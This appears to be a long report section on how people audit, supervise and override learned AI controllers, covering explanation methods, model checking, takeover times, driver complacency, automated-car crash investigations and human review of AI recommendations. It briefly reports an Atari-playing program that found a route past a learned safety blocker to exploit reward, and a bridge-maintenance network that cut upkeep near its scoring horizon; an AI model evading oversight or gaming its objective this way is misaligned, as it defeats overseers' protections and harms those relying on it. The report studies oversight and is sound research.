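Readable strategies can help people act. *Automatic discovery of interpretable planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Becker and Lieder, 2021) used a game in which a monkey climbs a tree along one of six routes. Each route has three steps with hidden gains or losses. Before the monkey moves, the player can reveal any of the 12 hidden values, losing 1 point for each, and must decide which to reveal and when to stop.

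The researchers calculated a near-perfect strategy for three versions of the game. Their algorithm, AI-Interpret, then searched for a short logical rule that reproduced the strategy's choices in recorded games. When no short rule worked, it set aside a group of choices that was small or hard to describe and tried again, until a rule scored close enough to the original strategy. The researchers turned these rules into flowcharts and worded the questions by hand. For the version with the largest values at the top of the tree, the flowchart amounts to revealing the top values until a 48 appears, then stopping.

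In three experiments, one group of online workers planned with the flowchart and another without it.

| Where values vary most | Clicks that match the flowchart, without and with it | Median score, without and with it | Average of the calculated strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step | 47%, 74% | 33.25, 36.80 | 39.97 |
| First step | 45%, 66% | 22.85, 24.45 | 30.14 |
| No difference | 34%, 54% | 4.00, 6.20 | 9.33 |

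Matching clicks increased significantly every time. Scores rose significantly in the first and last rows of the table, but not in the middle one (p = 0.14), where most people would look in the right place anyway. The scores are better evidence than the clicks, because the researchers paid people in the flowchart groups for following the flowchart.

However, none of these people had to judge whether the flowchart was right. Suppose someone altered it so that players stopped at the first gain they found at the top, whether 24 or 48. By a rough calculation, a player who followed the altered version perfectly would average about 33 points instead of about 39. That is no better than the typical score without a flowchart, yet every click would match the altered flowchart. To test auditing, researchers would have to plant errors like this one and count how many people noticed.

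A flowchart can also leave out faults in the strategy it describes. AI-Interpret keeps the choices that a simple rule can capture and may drop the rest. This works well for teaching, since a novice gains little from learning rare exceptions. But an auditor needs to see them, because a fault in a well-trained policy is likely to be rare and hard to fit into a simple rule.

### Explaining a trained network

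When no readable rule exists, developers can try to explain the network itself. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, survey the available methods and match them to stages of development and use. Three of the main kinds answer different questions about the maintenance network:

- Feature importance measures how strongly each input affects the choice of action. It might reveal that the latest reading matters much more than the year.
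- A counterfactual is a changed input that would have led to a different action, for example "the network would have done nothing if the reading had been 8 units lower".
- A surrogate decision tree is a small set of if-then questions that imitates the network, such as "Is the reading above the limit? Did the last repair take place more than three years ago?"

Feature importance can point an auditor towards a weakness. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to maintain three simulated bridges for 20 years. Each bridge has a condition from 0 (failed) to 9 (excellent). Every year the network chooses, for each bridge, among doing nothing, minor maintenance, major maintenance and replacement, which cost 0, 1, 2 and 4 units. The bridges share a budget of 10 units for every four years. Gross measured the importance of an input *f* as

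importance = |∂(network's output) / ∂*f*|

or how much the output changes for a small change in *f*, and averaged this over the situations that the network can reach. Bridge 1's condition had the most influence of the three bridges. Even when only bridge 3 was in bad shape, its condition ranked sixth among the seven inputs. An auditor who sees this should check whether the network neglects bridge 3.

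But an input can strongly affect the network's choices without mattering much for safety. When Gross replaced the ten condition grades of bridge 1 with three coarse ones, the probability of a bridge failure stayed at about 3.5%. The importance measure also depends on units. If inspectors graded bridges from 0 to 90 instead of 0 to 9, each bridge's condition would appear a tenth as important in an otherwise equivalent network.

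*Combining AI control systems and human decision support via robustness and criticality* (Woods, Grushin and colleagues, 2024) presents counterfactuals from the video game Beamrider. The program moved right when there was an obstacle on its left. It moved left when the image was altered to put the obstacle further to the right, and went straight ahead when the obstacle was removed, so the obstacle seems to have driven the decision. An ordinary network may change its choice after alterations too subtle to mean anything to a person, so Woods and colleagues first trained theirs to resist them. Their results are qualitative, and each counterfactual covers only one situation. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that understanding a complex model this way takes many queries.

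A surrogate tree covers every situation but may imitate the policy badly. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), trees that imitated two simulated rescue workers, a medic and an engineer, matched between 83% and 100% of their decisions across three kinds of behaviour. At 83%, an auditor who understood the tree perfectly would still mispredict about one decision in six. Even a tree that matches 99% of decisions may miss every fault if the policy goes wrong in 1% of them.

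Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction can't show whether explanations help auditors. Hurley and colleagues cite a 2023 review of experiments on explainable AI in which people performed very poorly even when they reported more understanding and trust. Studies are more informative when participants answer questions that have a right answer. In *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024), participants predicted a robot's next action in five random situations and, in a separate task, which goal it would reach, if any. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which 70 people, only some of whom received an explanation, had to identify what had caused a program's failures. The researchers measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately.

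*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* asked people to predict the program's next move "according to the explanation", so they could answer correctly even if the explanation were false. To test whether people understand the program, researchers have to compare people's predictions with what it does. Even then, the test doesn't measure whether people recognise a bad action.

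### Handing the check to a computer

Software can already do much of what the participants in the STL experiments attempted by hand. *SMT-Based Model Checking for Signal Temporal Logic*, from POSTECH in South Korea, presents a tool that checks whether a system satisfies an STL formula, up to given bounds. For systems that involve chance, the equivalent is probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability of a stated event.

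Gross used the tool COOL-MC to do this for the bridge network. The user supplies the trained policy, a model of the bridges and a property to check, such as the probability that any bridge fails within 20 years. Starting from the bridges' initial condition, the tool looks up the policy's action and uses the model to list every possible next state with its probability. It repeats this for each new state until it has covered every state the policy can reach. Since the policy fixes the action in each state, only the bridges' deterioration is left to chance.

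The probability of failure from a state *s* is then

P(*s*) = Σ (probability of moving from *s* to *s*′) × P(*s*′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states *s*′. P is 1 once a bridge has failed and 0 if all three are still standing at the end of year 20. For example, if a state in the last year has a 30% chance of failure, and a state in the year before has a 20% chance of leading to it and is otherwise safe, the earlier state has a 6% chance of failure (invented figures). Koutas and colleagues worked backwards in the same way to find their reference policy, but they also had to choose the best action at each step.

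| Event within 20 years | Probability under the trained network |
|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 3.55% |
| A bridge falls to condition 2 or below | 11.9% |
| A bridge falls to poor condition | 36.2% |
| The budget reaches zero | about 0.0001% |

Another policy would reduce the probability of failure to zero in this model, so the network is not optimal. The full model has 156,579 states and over 50 million transitions. Only 27,856 of those states matter for the first row, and the whole calculation took 51 seconds. Estimating the 3.55% figure to within 0.1 percentage points by simulation would take about 130,000 runs. The budget would reach zero only about once in 850,000 runs, so this would not occur in most simulation studies.

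People can also use the tool to test what-if questions without retraining the network. Gross changed the year input so that it always fell in the last four-year period, and the probability of failure rose from 3.55% to 7.5%. Gross concludes that the network had learned to cut back on maintenance near the end, because a bridge failure after year 20 does not count against its score. An owner who plans to keep the bridges longer would want to know this, and an average score over 20 years would not reveal it.

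### The model and the property still come from people

The probabilities are exact only for the model, and Gross stresses that its deterioration rates are artificial. The model also assumes that inspectors always record the true condition of a bridge, although Gross notes that in practice two inspectors can differ by several grades on the same component.

COOL-MC also requires a finite list of states and actions, and a policy with no memory. The maintenance network from the component problem receives noisy, continuous readings and keeps a memory between steps. To check it with COOL-MC, an auditor would first have to simplify the problem and perhaps train a different network.

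Choosing the right property to check is hard. Gross takes the bridge network's tendency to almost never spend its whole budget as a sign of caution, but the way the simulator handles unaffordable actions may also explain it. The three actions that the network selects in the most states cost 4, 6 and 4 units for a single year, and a budget of 10 can't cover such choices four years in a row. When the network selects an action that exceeds the remaining budget, the simulator substitutes the first affordable option on its list, which should be doing nothing on all three bridges. After two years at 4 units each, 2 units would be left. If the network then selected another 4-unit action, the bridges would get no maintenance and the 2 units would stay unspent.

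Gross does not report how often such substitutions happened, so this is only a possibility. An auditor could settle it by having the tool calculate the probability that the network ever selects work the budget can't cover. The original property is clear and the tool calculated it correctly, but a low value can mean either careful spending or unrepaired bridges.

Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to errors in carrying them out. Translating a requirement into logic takes considerable skill, according to *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025). Engineers have begun to use language models for this, but the models make mistakes, so a person has to check the resulting formula. The STL experiments suggest that people will often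 miss the errors.

A property such as "no bridge fails within 20 years" is much shorter than a full description of a policy, and an auditor can test it on policies whose faults are already known. For example, the check should give a high probability of failure for a policy that never orders work. If it doesn't, the auditor should correct the property or the model before using them to judge the network.

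## Monitoring in real time and taking over

A supervisor has to keep up with the machine, while an auditor can pause a replay, leave a model checker running overnight or ask a colleague. The supervisor of a car on a motorway has a few seconds to respond. In the maintenance problem, each step lasts about a year, so an engineer who takes a month to order a repair will usually still be in time.

### The seconds a takeover uses

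To take over, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, decide what to do and do it. The takeover works only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

where acting includes the time the machine needs to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry. The split between the steps is invented.

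| Step | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the car is not slowing down | 1.0 s | 30 m |
| Understand that the lorry is stationary | 0.7 s | 21 m |
| Decide to brake | 0.3 s | 9 m |
| Move a foot to the pedal and press it | 0.5 s | 15 m |
| Total before the brakes work | 2.5 s | 75 m |

Braking hard, at 8 m/s², then takes another 30² / (2 × 8) = 56 metres. The driver therefore needs 131 metres in total and must start responding at least 4.4 seconds before the car would reach the lorry.

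An ordinary driver can brake on seeing the lorry, but a supervisor also has to work out whether the car will brake by itself. If the car normally brakes at a comfortable 4 m/s², it starts 112 metres from the obstacle, and until then it behaves the same whether or not it has detected the lorry. A supervisor who waits for that point and then takes another 2.5 seconds to start braking has about 37 metres left and hits the lorry at 62 km/h. To be safe, the supervisor must step in before the car has done anything wrong, and many interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary.

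Measured takeover times vary a lot. In a 2017 driving simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 people took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control when the car signalled them to in non-emergency conditions. People respond faster when they see danger, so the longest times are a poor guide to emergencies. But these drivers were also told when to take over, whereas people supervising a controller that fails silently must first notice the problem themselves.

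Understanding what a system is doing can take much longer than pressing a pedal. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) notes that industrial plant operators who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring an automatic system lacks that feel and has to act on minimal information in an emergency. They may also have lost some skill through lack of practice, when an emergency calls for more skill than usual.

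Bainbridge concludes from these time limits that operators can shut down a process by hand if they can leave it for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, responses heavily practised on a realistic simulator may give them enough time to do so. If a failure develops within a few seconds and without warning, the response has to be automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

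### Long watches and reliable machines

The calculations so far assume that the supervisor is paying attention. During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Every few minutes it made a double step, which they had to report. Over a two-hour watch, they missed roughly 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% in each later half-hour.

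Bainbridge cites Mackworth to argue that even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concludes that monitoring for unlikely faults is "humanly impossible" and should be left to automatic alarms. Mackworth's figures alone don't support such a strong conclusion, since his observers still caught most of the signals after two hours. However, they had something to report every few minutes, while the supervisor of a good controller may wait weeks for a fault.

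Even with alarms, someone has to notice when an alarm itself has failed. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they will, because, as Bainbridge points out, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Attention also depends on how well the machine has worked so far. People may check an automatic system too little because it seems reliable, which researchers call complacency. Raja Parasuraman and two colleagues demonstrated this in 1993 in a simulated cockpit, where participants steered and managed fuel by hand while monitoring an automatic system that was supposed to deal with engine faults. Participants caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. People did much better when monitoring was their only task.

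A later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both novices and experts when other tasks competed for their attention, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias, a related problem, also affects teams, and neither training nor instructions prevent it, so telling drivers to stay alert is unlikely to be enough.

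Averages over many failures may overstate how well supervisors perform, because supervisors expect more failures after seeing the first. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, focused on the first failure after a run of correct operation. That failure matters most for a controller that rarely fails, since the supervisor may never see a second.

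This doesn't mean that a more reliable controller is more dangerous. The fault rates in the table are invented. The alert driver misses 10% of faults and the complacent driver misses 67%, which was the miss rate in the constant condition of the 1993 experiment.

| | Faults per 100,000 km | Share the driver misses | Faults nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version, alert driver | 100 | 10% | 10 |
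| Better version, alert driver | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Better version, complacent driver | 10 | 67% | 6.7 |

Even with a complacent driver, the better version is safer than the early one, but complacency cancels most of the improvement. A developer who assumed drivers would stay as alert as they were with the early version would expect one unstopped fault but get nearly seven.

### Drivers who supervise their cars

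Millions of people now supervise an automated controller when they drive. Most findings from official investigations concern crashes, and not all the systems involved are learned controllers in the sense used here.

Ford's BlueCruise steers within a lane and keeps its distance from other traffic on motorways. It is best grouped with older driver-assistance systems, though the driver's task is much the same as with newer ones. In March 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, published findings on two BlueCruise crashes that killed three people in early 2024. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that both cars hit stationary vehicles, and that neither the drivers nor the systems braked or steered away.

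The driver in San Antonio was probably distracted by a navigation system. According to *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes*, the car gave two alerts to watch the road about 30 seconds before the crash. At more than 70 miles an hour, a car covers over 900 metres in that time, far more than the 131 metres calculated above. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk, using a phone and travelling at 72 miles an hour through a work zone with a limit of 45. Alcohol and speed make that crash weaker evidence about supervision in general. But the NTSB also found that the driver-monitoring systems had failed to detect glances away from the road.

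Attention warnings can change drivers' behaviour without restoring their attention. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, 14 people each drove a Tesla for a month with Autopilot, the company's older driver-assistance system. They triggered 3,858 warnings over more than 12,000 miles. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, but a driver can meet a sensor's requirement by touching the wheel without looking at the road.

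Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, handles city streets as well as motorways and still requires an attentive driver. According to Tesla's release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, a neural network trained on video replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving. From that version on, one can reasonably call FSD a learned controller, at least in cities.

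NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's FSD can detect that glare, fog or dust has degraded its view and alert the driver "with sufficient time to respond", which is the condition the takeover inequality describes. The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. It began in October 2024, and NHTSA upgraded it in March 2026 after counting nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* says NHTSA found that the system fails to warn drivers in common conditions such as sun glare, and that Tesla may be under-reporting crashes. In July, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which refers more cautiously to a "potential failure" to alert the driver in time.

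The fatal crash in that count happened in Arizona in November 2023, before version 12 reached customers, so it is evidence about supervising an earlier version of FSD, not the later, learned one.

Other faults occur without any loss of visibility. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of 2.88 million Teslas after reports that FSD had run red lights and changed lanes into oncoming traffic. Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) gives the totals as 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A driver who sees a red light can still be surprised, because a car that is going to run it may look normal until it should have started braking.

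Taking over can itself cause harm. In July 2026, the NTSB found that a Tesla driver had overridden the car's automated system by fully pressing the accelerator before the car hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* calls the system Autopilot, but Campbell's (2026) *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* calls it Full Self-Driving.

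The same uncertainty affects more recent crashes. In October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a Californian motorway, past cones and flares, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* notes that investigators had not independently confirmed that the system was active. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026), published in November, reports on federal records that are partly redacted and group Autopilot and FSD together. Records like these can't be used to assess how people supervise a learned controller separately from how they supervise an older one.

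Even complete crash records would not show what share of faults drivers catch. A driver who brakes in time for a red light that the car was about to run leaves no crash to investigate, so the records omit almost all of supervision's successes. They do show that supervision sometimes fails badly, even when the driver has plenty of time. Measuring how often it fails requires studies that record every fault, whether or not the driver caught it.

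### A person who blocked every bad move

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did record every fault, in a setting where people had as much time as they needed. They wanted a program to learn by trial and error without ever making a disastrous error. They used three Atari games and defined one outcome in each as a catastrophe: moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

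One of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the program chose a catastrophic action, the watcher replaced it with a safe one and the program received a penalty. The researchers then trained a second network, the blocker, to imitate the watcher's decisions. The blocker took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little, because a single missed catastrophe counted as a failure.

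In Pong and Space Invaders, the blocker stopped every catastrophe and the programs still learned to play well. The Pong blocker even held back a program that had been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was harder because a player can earn more points by dying at the right moment and repeating part of the first level than by struggling through the second. An early blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the program found another, which was to move to the top right corner of the screen and wait for the Coyote. The blocker's training data probably contained nothing similar, and the death rate rose almost to what it would have been without oversight. Saunders and colleagues call the program adversarial in the sense that its search for higher scores also finds what the blocker misses, even though defeating the blocker is not its goal.

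The watchers had also made mistakes. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. The rate without oversight was 0.005, fifty times as high. Even at the lowest rate, the program would die about 1,600 times in 16 million frames.

The blocker also had to stay in place after the program was trained. In Pong, the trained program still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100 games. The attempts stopped only when the researchers switched off both further learning and random choices, so the program was apparently forgetting and relearning how bad catastrophes were. A good record is therefore less reassuring for a controller that is still learning than for one that its developers have frozen.

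The human time required is

*C* = *t* × *ρ* × *N*

where *t* is the time a person needs per observation, *ρ* is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and *N* is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the program had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, *ρ* rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from a program that careful would take about 110 days of continuous watching, or 333 working days of eight hours.

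The formula also shows that this was an easy test of human attention. The Pong watcher had something to block about every 133 seconds (0.8 × 166). With the careful program, the watcher would have something to block only once every 22 hours, and few people would still be looking at the right moment. Saunders and colleagues had also picked catastrophes that a player can avoid by changing only the last move, so the watcher needed no skill at the game. Some failures, such as that of a neglected bridge, can't be prevented by a last-moment correction.

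### Situations a controller cannot tell apart

Nobody can watch everything, so the obvious way to reduce the work is to have people watch only when the controller is likely to go wrong. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict those moments. Their example is a car trained in a simulator without ambulances. On a real road, the car's software may represent an ambulance as just another large vehicle and drive on instead of pulling over. It will be as confident as usual, because nothing in its inputs is unusual.

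They define a blind spot as a situation, as the program represents it, that matches at least one real situation where the program's action is unacceptable. One report that the car failed to pull over for an ambulance therefore proves a blind spot, but a hundred reports that it was right to drive on past large vehicles do not rule one out, because those vehicles may not have included an ambulance.

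What the program can learn depends on how people give feedback, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared five ways.

| Feedback | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Expert judges the program's action in random situations | People do not naturally give feedback this way |
| Expert only shows their own action in random situations | A different action may be just as good |
| Expert performs the whole task | The same, and a good driver may never enter the dangerous situations |
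| Expert performs the task, then judges the actions that differed | Still covers only the expert's own route |
| Expert watches the program and corrects it | Covers only situations that the program gets into |

Corrections were informative because a person giving them judges the program's own actions. Demonstrations sometimes missed important errors, but in other cases they helped the program avoid dangerous regions. In two simple games, the resulting model predicted blind spots better than the comparison methods, and the program could use it to request help selectively.

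The corrections in this study came from a simulated expert that never got tired. The method treats an uncorrected action as acceptable. If a real supervisor missed two-thirds of faults, as participants did in the constant condition of the 1993 experiment, most bad actions would enter the data as good ones. The predictor would then learn the supervisor's blind spots as well as the controller's. The predictor also relies on the ambulance having a visible feature, such as its size, that distinguishes it from most other vehicles.

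Later work also calls a person only when necessary. In 2019, Ramakrishnan and several of the same colleagues extended the method to cover the human partner's blind spots too, so that either the human or the machine can act, whichever is likely to do better. In ThriftyDAgger, which Ryan Hoque and colleagues published in 2021, a robot hands over control when a situation looks unfamiliar or success seems unlikely. They tested it with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots. This saves attention, but the person now depends on the machine to detect when it needs help, and NHTSA doubts that FSD can do this in fog.

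### One person, many machines

If machines need help only now and then, one person can look after several. Researchers in human–robot interaction call the maximum number the fan-out:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine can run unattended before its performance drops too far, and interaction time is how long a person needs to restore it. If a delivery robot runs for 5 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out, or number of robots one operator can handle, is (5 + 1) / 1 = 6. The operator helps each robot in turn and gets back to the first just as it needs help again.

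Interaction time has to include the time a person needs to understand what a robot has been doing. If that adds a minute, the fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5.

The formula also assumes that the robots need help one at a time, in a regular order. In practice, two may need help at once, while at other times none does. The next table assumes instead that both times vary randomly, following exponential distributions with the same averages of 5 minutes and 1 minute.

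| Robots per operator | Share of time at least one robot is waiting | Average wait for help |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 23 seconds |
| 4 | 28% | 39 seconds |
| 6 | 58% | 85 seconds |

At the supposed maximum of six robots, at least one is waiting more than half the time. A delivery robot that stands on a pavement while it waits may be merely annoying, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second would cover more than two and a half kilometres during the average wait.

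Even this table is optimistic, because it treats the robots' problems as independent. Fog affects every vehicle in the area at once, and if all six robots need help together, the last one waits five minutes before the operator starts on it. Learned controllers make simultaneous problems more likely, since a company will usually install the same network in the whole fleet. If one car misreads an ambulance, the others would misread it too, and a street closure or a bad software update can confuse dozens of cars in the same minute. A company that plans for one operator per six vehicles therefore needs vehicles that can stop safely and wait without help. It should also set staffing by its worst hour, because average demand is a poor guide to demand in that hour.

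## Approving or overriding single decisions

Many controllers propose an action, such as an order, a dose or a payment, and wait for a person to approve or replace it. The person can take their time over one decision, whereas a fleet operator has to split attention among machines that need help at unpredictable times. Even under these good conditions, supervision can do more harm than good.

### When a review pays

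Suppose a share *p* of the proposals are faulty. The overseer catches a share *H* of the faulty ones, and each catch avoids a loss *L*. The overseer also overrides a share *F* of the sound ones, and each of those mistakes costs *C*. If it costs *k* to look at one proposal, review pays when

*pHL* > (1 − *p*)*FC* + *k*

The left side is the average gain per proposal, and the right side is the average loss. Suppose the overseer from the start of the report, with *H* = 0.60 and *F* = 0.10, reviews a controller that errs in 1% of its decisions. Even if reviewing takes no time or effort, 0.006 × *L* has to exceed 0.099 × *C*, so catching a fault must prevent more than 16.5 times as much harm as a wrong override causes.

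An overseer with the same sensitivity can object less often or more often. The table gives the net gain per 1,000 decisions in units of *C*, again with *k* = 0.

| Readiness to object | *H* | *F* | *L* must exceed | Net gain if *L* = 20*C* | Net gain if *L* = 100*C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.01 | 4.7*C* | 32 | 200 |
| As in the example | 0.60 | 0.10 | 16.5*C* | 21 | 501 |
| High | 0.90 | 0.40 | 44*C* | −216 | 504 |

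The reluctant overseer misses nearly 80% of the faults, yet does best when *L* is 20 times *C* and worst when *L* is 100 times *C*. An employer who only tells overseers to "be careful" leaves out what they most need to know, which is how bad each kind of mistake is.

Both *L* and *C* also depend on what the overseer does instead. In the invented cost estimates for the maintenance problem, a dangerous year is one close to failure, when doing nothing costs 160, a repair 40 and a replacement 130. In a routine year, the network's choice costs 28, doing nothing 31 and a replacement 118. An engineer who repairs in the dangerous year and at worst skips a repair in the routine one has *L* = 120 and *C* = 3, and gains about 0.4 per decision reviewed. An engineer who spots the same faults but always orders a replacement has *L* = 30 and *C* = 90, and loses nearly 9 per decision reviewed.

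Choosing which decisions to review can matter more than either. Suppose a filter picks 50 of 1,000 decisions, including 8 of the 10 faulty ones. The overseer then catches about 5 faults instead of 6, but raises about 4 false alarms instead of 99, so review is worthwhile when *L* exceeds 0.9*C*. However, the overseer never sees the two faults that the filter missed, and a learned filter may miss the same things as the controller.

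### Ordering stock

People improved on an algorithm's decisions in an inventory game. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 participants in a classroom ordered clothing stock to meet demand taken from real sales data. Unsold goods cost money to store, and sales are lost when an item is out of stock. Orders may arrive late or never. The score is the player's profit divided by the profit from serving every customer with no stock ever left over, so even excellent play scores well below 1.

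The advice came from either a standard formula or a language model. The formula estimates demand from past sales, sets a target for total stock and orders enough to reach it. The language model received the formula's order and assumptions and could recommend a different order. Participants played up to three games each, one under each of three arrangements, for a total of 187 games.

| Arrangement | Score with a person | Score without one |
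|---|---|---|
| Person decides after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 | 0.376 |
| Person decides after seeing both orders and the model's reasons | 0.534 | 0.482 |
| Model decides, and the person may send it guidance every four periods | 0.464 | 0.482 |

In the first two rows, people scored significantly higher than the automated method (p = 0.0098 and p = 0.000009), and Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance. In the last row, human guidance made no measurable improvement, as the confidence intervals for the model with and without it overlap. Someone who gives general advice every four periods can't correct an individual wrong order. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger model or a better way of giving guidance might change this result.

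The overrides show where people helped. In one game, some orders never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as stock in transit. Suppose the target is 100 units, with 10 on the shelf and 40 on their way. The formula orders 50. If the 40 units are lost, the right order is 90, and a person who notices that the delivery is long overdue can stop counting it. The language model sometimes failed to do this, and in the later periods of that game participants ordered well above its recommendation. In another game, involving a blazer, they ordered less than the model recommended in summer and more as autumn approached.

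This is encouraging evidence for human review, but the formula's advice was easy to improve on. The formula assumes that demand is stable and that every order arrives, and both assumptions were false in the game in ways a person could see on the screen. Neither adviser was a policy trained on the task, and one trained in a simulator that included lost orders might have left people much less to correct. Everyone also had at least the formula's advice, so the experiment doesn't show how people would have done on their own.

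Baek and colleagues also tested whether individuals benefited, since the average could rise even if weak players only copied the model and strong ones ignored it. Each person's benchmark was the better of the model's score and their own score without the model. Nobody played the same game both with and without the model, so they compared groups. If 70% of benchmark scores fall at or below some value, but only 40% of the scores achieved with the model do, then at least 30% of people must have beaten their benchmark. The largest such gap in each of the three games gave lower bounds of 60%, 30% and 36% on the share of people who did. With only about 20 people in each group, chance can produce a largest gap of up to about 20 points on average between groups that don't differ, so the 60% is fairly solid but the other two are not.

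Small corrections may be worth discouraging. Baek and colleagues cite a 2009 analysis by Fildes and colleagues of forecasts at four supply-chain companies. Small human adjustments tended to make the forecasts less accurate, while large ones tended to improve them. Planners probably make large changes only for a specific reason, such as a lost delivery, but may make small ones just because they want to contribute.

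### Doctors and unsafe doses

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The simulated patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The physicians chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw a computer's recommendation and chose again.

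The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves but made them look like the output of a reinforcement-learning system. Each physician saw four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, with far too much or too little of at least one drug. They then said whether they would stop the computer if it were about to give the doses automatically.

The physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. If asking for a senior colleague's opinion also counts as catching the error, the first figure rises to 92%. The paper's summary compares this 92% with the 29%, which overstates how well the physicians distinguished unsafe recommendations from safe ones, because they also asked for a senior colleague's opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations. If those requests are counted too, the false alarm rate would be between 36% and 65%.

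These figures give a *d*′ of about 1.5, almost the same as the example overseer's. But the physicians objected much more freely, which suits a setting where an unsafe dose does far more harm than a needless check. They also knew nobody had yet tested the system on new patients, and they were under no time pressure.

The researchers made the unsafe doses extreme so that most specialists would agree they were unsafe, and they accept that this may overstate how often physicians would stop a bad recommendation. Nobody knows the best dose for a given sepsis patient, and the physicians' own first choices varied widely, so some of the 29% may reflect legitimate disagreement.

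An unsafe recommendation can also do harm even if physicians don't accept it. After seeing one, physicians changed the vasopressor dose by 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute on average, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. Physicians who changed the dose most tended to ask for a second opinion. A hospital that counted only accepted recommendations would miss this influence.

Other people in the room had less effect. In one of the two unsafe cases, the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two physicians, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe dose to allowing it. Junior physicians were also more willing to ask for help (70%, compared with 28% of senior physicians), so a junior physician with a senior one on call may be a safer overseer than a junior physician alone.

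The computer's screen gave four kinds of explanation. It described how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, predicted the change in the risk of death, ranked the five most important inputs and listed the three most influential training cases. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the physicians looked. The screen drew 962 fixations on average when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, but nearly all the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew about 94 fixations each in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

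With so few physicians, the study could easily have missed a real effect on where they looked. Since everyone saw all four explanations, it also can't show whether physicians would have caught fewer unsafe doses without them. The study gives another reason to distrust questionnaires. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness overall, but their ratings of each type did not correlate with how often they looked at it.

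### A controller's own solution in disguise

A physician who stops a safe dose may have a good reason or may just prefer a different style. Researchers could separate the two in air traffic control, where a conflict means that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. They could record how controllers resolve conflicts and later present the recordings to them as a machine's solutions. Each controller would judge some of their own solutions and some from colleagues who had resolved the same conflict differently but just as safely.

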